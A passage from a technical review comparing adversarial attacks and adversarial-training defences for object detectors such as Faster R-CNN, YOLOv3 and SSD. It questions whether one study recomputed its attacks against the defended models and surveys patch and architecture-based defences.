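| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

With the same robust backbone, the three heads score within 2.5 points of one another under attack. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a ConvNeXt-T of similar size adds 4 to 7 points. DN-DETR's transformer head gives a small advantage with the ResNet-50 and none with the ConvNeXt-T.

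Part of the ConvNeXt's advantage comes from its pre-training rather than its design. The robust ConvNeXt-T correctly classified 48.8 percent of attacked ImageNet images, compared with 36.4 percent for the ResNet-50. Li and colleagues also tried another research group's ConvNeXt-T, which had reached only 44.4 percent with a different form of adversarial training. With that backbone, Faster R-CNN scored 29.8 under attack instead of 32.4. Better adversarial training of classifiers should therefore also make the detectors built on them more robust.

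The results also suggest that computation is better used in the backbone than in the detection heads. When Li and colleagues added three blocks to the ConvNeXt-T backbone and made the heads smaller, all three detectors became slightly more accurate, both on clean images and under attack, and ran at least as fast as before. Faster R-CNN's score under attack rose from 32.4 to 33.3, while its parameter count fell from 45 to 39 million.

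Even the best of these detectors loses about 40 percent of its clean score to perturbations that are hard to see. The remaining errors are also dangerous, because with the ResNet-50 the attack mainly makes the defended detectors miss objects or report objects where there is only background. On small objects, such as distant pedestrians, they score only 5 to 6 points on COCO's stricter average under attack, compared with 22 to 27 on large ones.

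### Did Winter and colleagues attack the defended detectors?

Winter and colleagues write that they tested their defended detectors against "the same set of attacks" as in their comparison of attacks. They don't say whether they recomputed the perturbations on each defended detector or reused the images computed on the original detectors, but the results point clearly to reuse.

The YOLOv3 trained on OSFD images scores 73.5 on clean images and 73.9 on images attacked by CAA at ε = 10, an attack that lowers the undefended YOLOv3 from 75.8 to 12.3. An attacker with access to the defended model should be able to do at least some damage, but this attack has no measurable effect. Eight of the 24 fine-tuned versions of YOLOv3, including all six trained on a mixture of attacks, score higher on at least one set of attacked images than on clean ones. No version of Faster R-CNN does, although two of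 those trained on mixtures of OSFD and EBAD come within half a point of their clean score.

The result for the detector fine-tuned on clean images also suggests that the attack was not recomputed for each detector. Against EBAD at ε = 10, this detector scores more than twice as high as the original YOLOv3. Yet clean training gives almost no protection against an attacker who recomputes the perturbation. In Li and colleagues' test, such an attack reduced the score of a Faster R-CNN trained on clean VOC images from 80.4 to 0.1. EBAD is a weaker attack than theirs, but the improvement is much easier to explain if the EBAD images were computed for the original parameters.

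The computing time is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. At 44 seconds per image, computing new OSFD test images for all 24 versions of YOLOv3 would take about two months on the graphics card used for timing. Winter and colleagues had a supercomputer, so they could have done it, but they would probably have mentioned such an effort.

Their paper could suggest otherwise, because they write that they generated adversarial examples with full access to the tested detector, to represent its worst case. But this seems to describe the training images, which they made while the detector was still undefended.

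If the test images are fixed, the scores are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues. Both groups defended a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 and tested it on the VOC2007 test set at the same overlap threshold, but almost everything else differs.

| | Winter and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | detector trained on COCO | backbone adversarially trained on ImageNet |
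| Training images | about 5,000, attacked once | 16,551, attacked throughout training |
| Test attack | OSFD, on the backbone's features | PGD, on the label loss |
| Largest pixel change | 7, before resizing | 8 |
| Detector the attack targets | probably the undefended one | the defended one |
| Undefended score, clean and attacked | 79.3 and 3.4 | 80.4 and 0.1 |
| Defended score, clean and attacked | 74.5 and 67.4 | 69.7 and 32.2 |

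The defended detector loses 10 percent of its score in one test and 54 percent in the other. The most important difference between the tests is probably which detector the attack targets. In the test with the 10 percent loss, the perturbations were designed for parameters the defended model no longer has, and the model had already trained on thousands of perturbations made the same way. Attack strength cannot explain the gap, because both attacks reduce an undefended detector's score to almost zero with similar pixel changes. Training on COCO could explain part of the higher clean score.

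Someone could easily settle the question by running 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8 on the OSFD-trained Faster R-CNN, then running OSFD again on the new parameters. The score would very likely fall well below 67.4, but nobody knows how far. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* recomputes its attacks for each of its 61 detectors, so the procedure is practical even on a large scale.

A fixed test only measures how well the defence works against attackers who have no access to the defended model, but such attackers are realistic. Suppose a company downloads the public YOLOv3, fine-tunes it on OSFD images and keeps the new parameters secret. An attacker who guesses the starting point can compute OSFD images on the public version. The company's detector scores 69.1 on those images, compared with 8.3 if the company had fine-tuned it only on clean photographs. The test with OSFD images from Faster R-CNN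 is useful in the same way, because it measures transfer to YOLOv3 however Winter and colleagues ran the other tests. In that test, the OSFD-trained YOLOv3 scores 69.8 and the one fine-tuned on clean photographs scores 23.3.

Keeping the defended detector secret gives only limited protection, because an attacker could follow the published training procedure to build a similar one and use it as the surrogate. In Li and colleagues' transfer tests, perturbations computed on one adversarially trained detector still did considerable damage to others. Winter and colleagues' ranking of training attacks, including the advantage of mixtures, therefore applies to an attacker who works with an undefended model, and might be different for one who adapts.

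### Do mixed perturbations help against an adaptive attacker?

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a defence against patches and patterned clothing, provides some evidence that mixing helps. It adds two kinds of perturbation to each training image and updates both with FreeAT. A faint perturbation, with a budget of 4, covers the whole image, and much stronger ones, with a budget of 64, go into small patches on about half of the objects. Each patch has a random position inside the object's box, because a fixed position would reveal where the box is. The method divides each patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where changes do the most harm. Training starts from an adversarially pre-trained backbone.

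The researchers tested how well Faster R-CNN detects people and recomputed every attack against the defended detector. AdvPatch is a printable patch, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover a person's clothes with a pattern. The tests were digital, and the two clothing attacks used simulated people.

| Defence | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Best of ten defences without adversarial training | 64.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
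| MTD | 54.6 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| Robust backbone and faint perturbations | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Most of the ten other defences are designed to find and remove patches or to filter out unusual features. None of the ten kept more than 6 points against patterned clothing. Adversarial training on faint perturbations did much better, although the training included no patches or patterns.

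Training on square patches alone gave a score of 35.4 against AdvPatch, slightly below that of the undefended detector, and less than 2 against both clothing attacks. Adding the faint perturbation raised the AdvPatch score to 72.8 and the clothing scores to 24.9 and 19.5. Combining different kinds of perturbation can therefore help even when the attacker adapts, which makes the mixtures of Winter and colleagues more plausible as a defence. But PBCAT combines its perturbations within one image and keeps recomputing them, so its results don't show that a fixed mixture would hold.

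The protection also varies between detectors. Training on faint perturbations made FCOS more vulnerable to AdvPatch, lowering its score from 53.9 to 29.9. On DN-DETR, PBCAT reached 56.8 against AdvCaT but only 16.8 against AdvTexture. A defence that works for one detection head may need separate testing for another, at least against attacks not used in training.

*AdROD* (2026), a study of detectors for self-driving cars, also found that adversarial training works against attacks similar to those used in training but less well against different ones. A detector trained on attacks against people was noticeably worse at resisting patches on stop signs, where both the class and the type of patch were new.

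Changing the architecture might make the protection less specific. *LipSSD* rebuilds most of SSD from layers that cannot amplify a perturbation, which limits how much a small change in the image can alter the class scores. It trains a slightly relaxed version of this detector and an ordinary SSD with MTD, then attacks each with full access to the model. The attacks keep the perturbation's L2 norm within 5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 300 by 300 image, that changes each pixel value by only about 2.5 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, so the results are not comparable with those at a budget of 8.

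| Test attack | Used in training? | SSD with MTD | LipSSD with MTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | – | 64.1 | 61.2 |
| Label attack | yes | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| Box attack | yes | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| DAG | no | 15.1 | 20.3 |
| TOG, fabrication | no | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| TOG, vanishing | no | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| TOG, mislabelling | no | 38.4 | 53.7 |

The new architecture is slightly worse against the attacks used in training and better against all four others. Most of the gains are small, and the lowest score, which matters most when the attacker can choose the attack, falls from 15.1 to 13.2. The results also confirm that MTD protects against an adaptive attacker, since an SSD without it scores less than 2 under all of these attacks.

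*ARMOR* (2026) reduces the computation needed for training on aerial photographs, where annotated data are scarce. It masks the background and puts random patches on the objects instead of optimised ones, so it needs no attack during training. The paper reports that the defence also resists attackers who know about it. If others can confirm this, defences against patches may not always need to recompute the attack at every training step.

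A defender could also keep responding to new attacks. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) repeatedly computes a patch against YOLOv10 and trains the detector to resist it, so each new patch targets the hardened detector. Patches from later rounds worked better on other detectors than earlier ones did, so each round of defence also gives the attacker a better surrogate. The study concludes that adversarial training alone is not enough to stop such patches.
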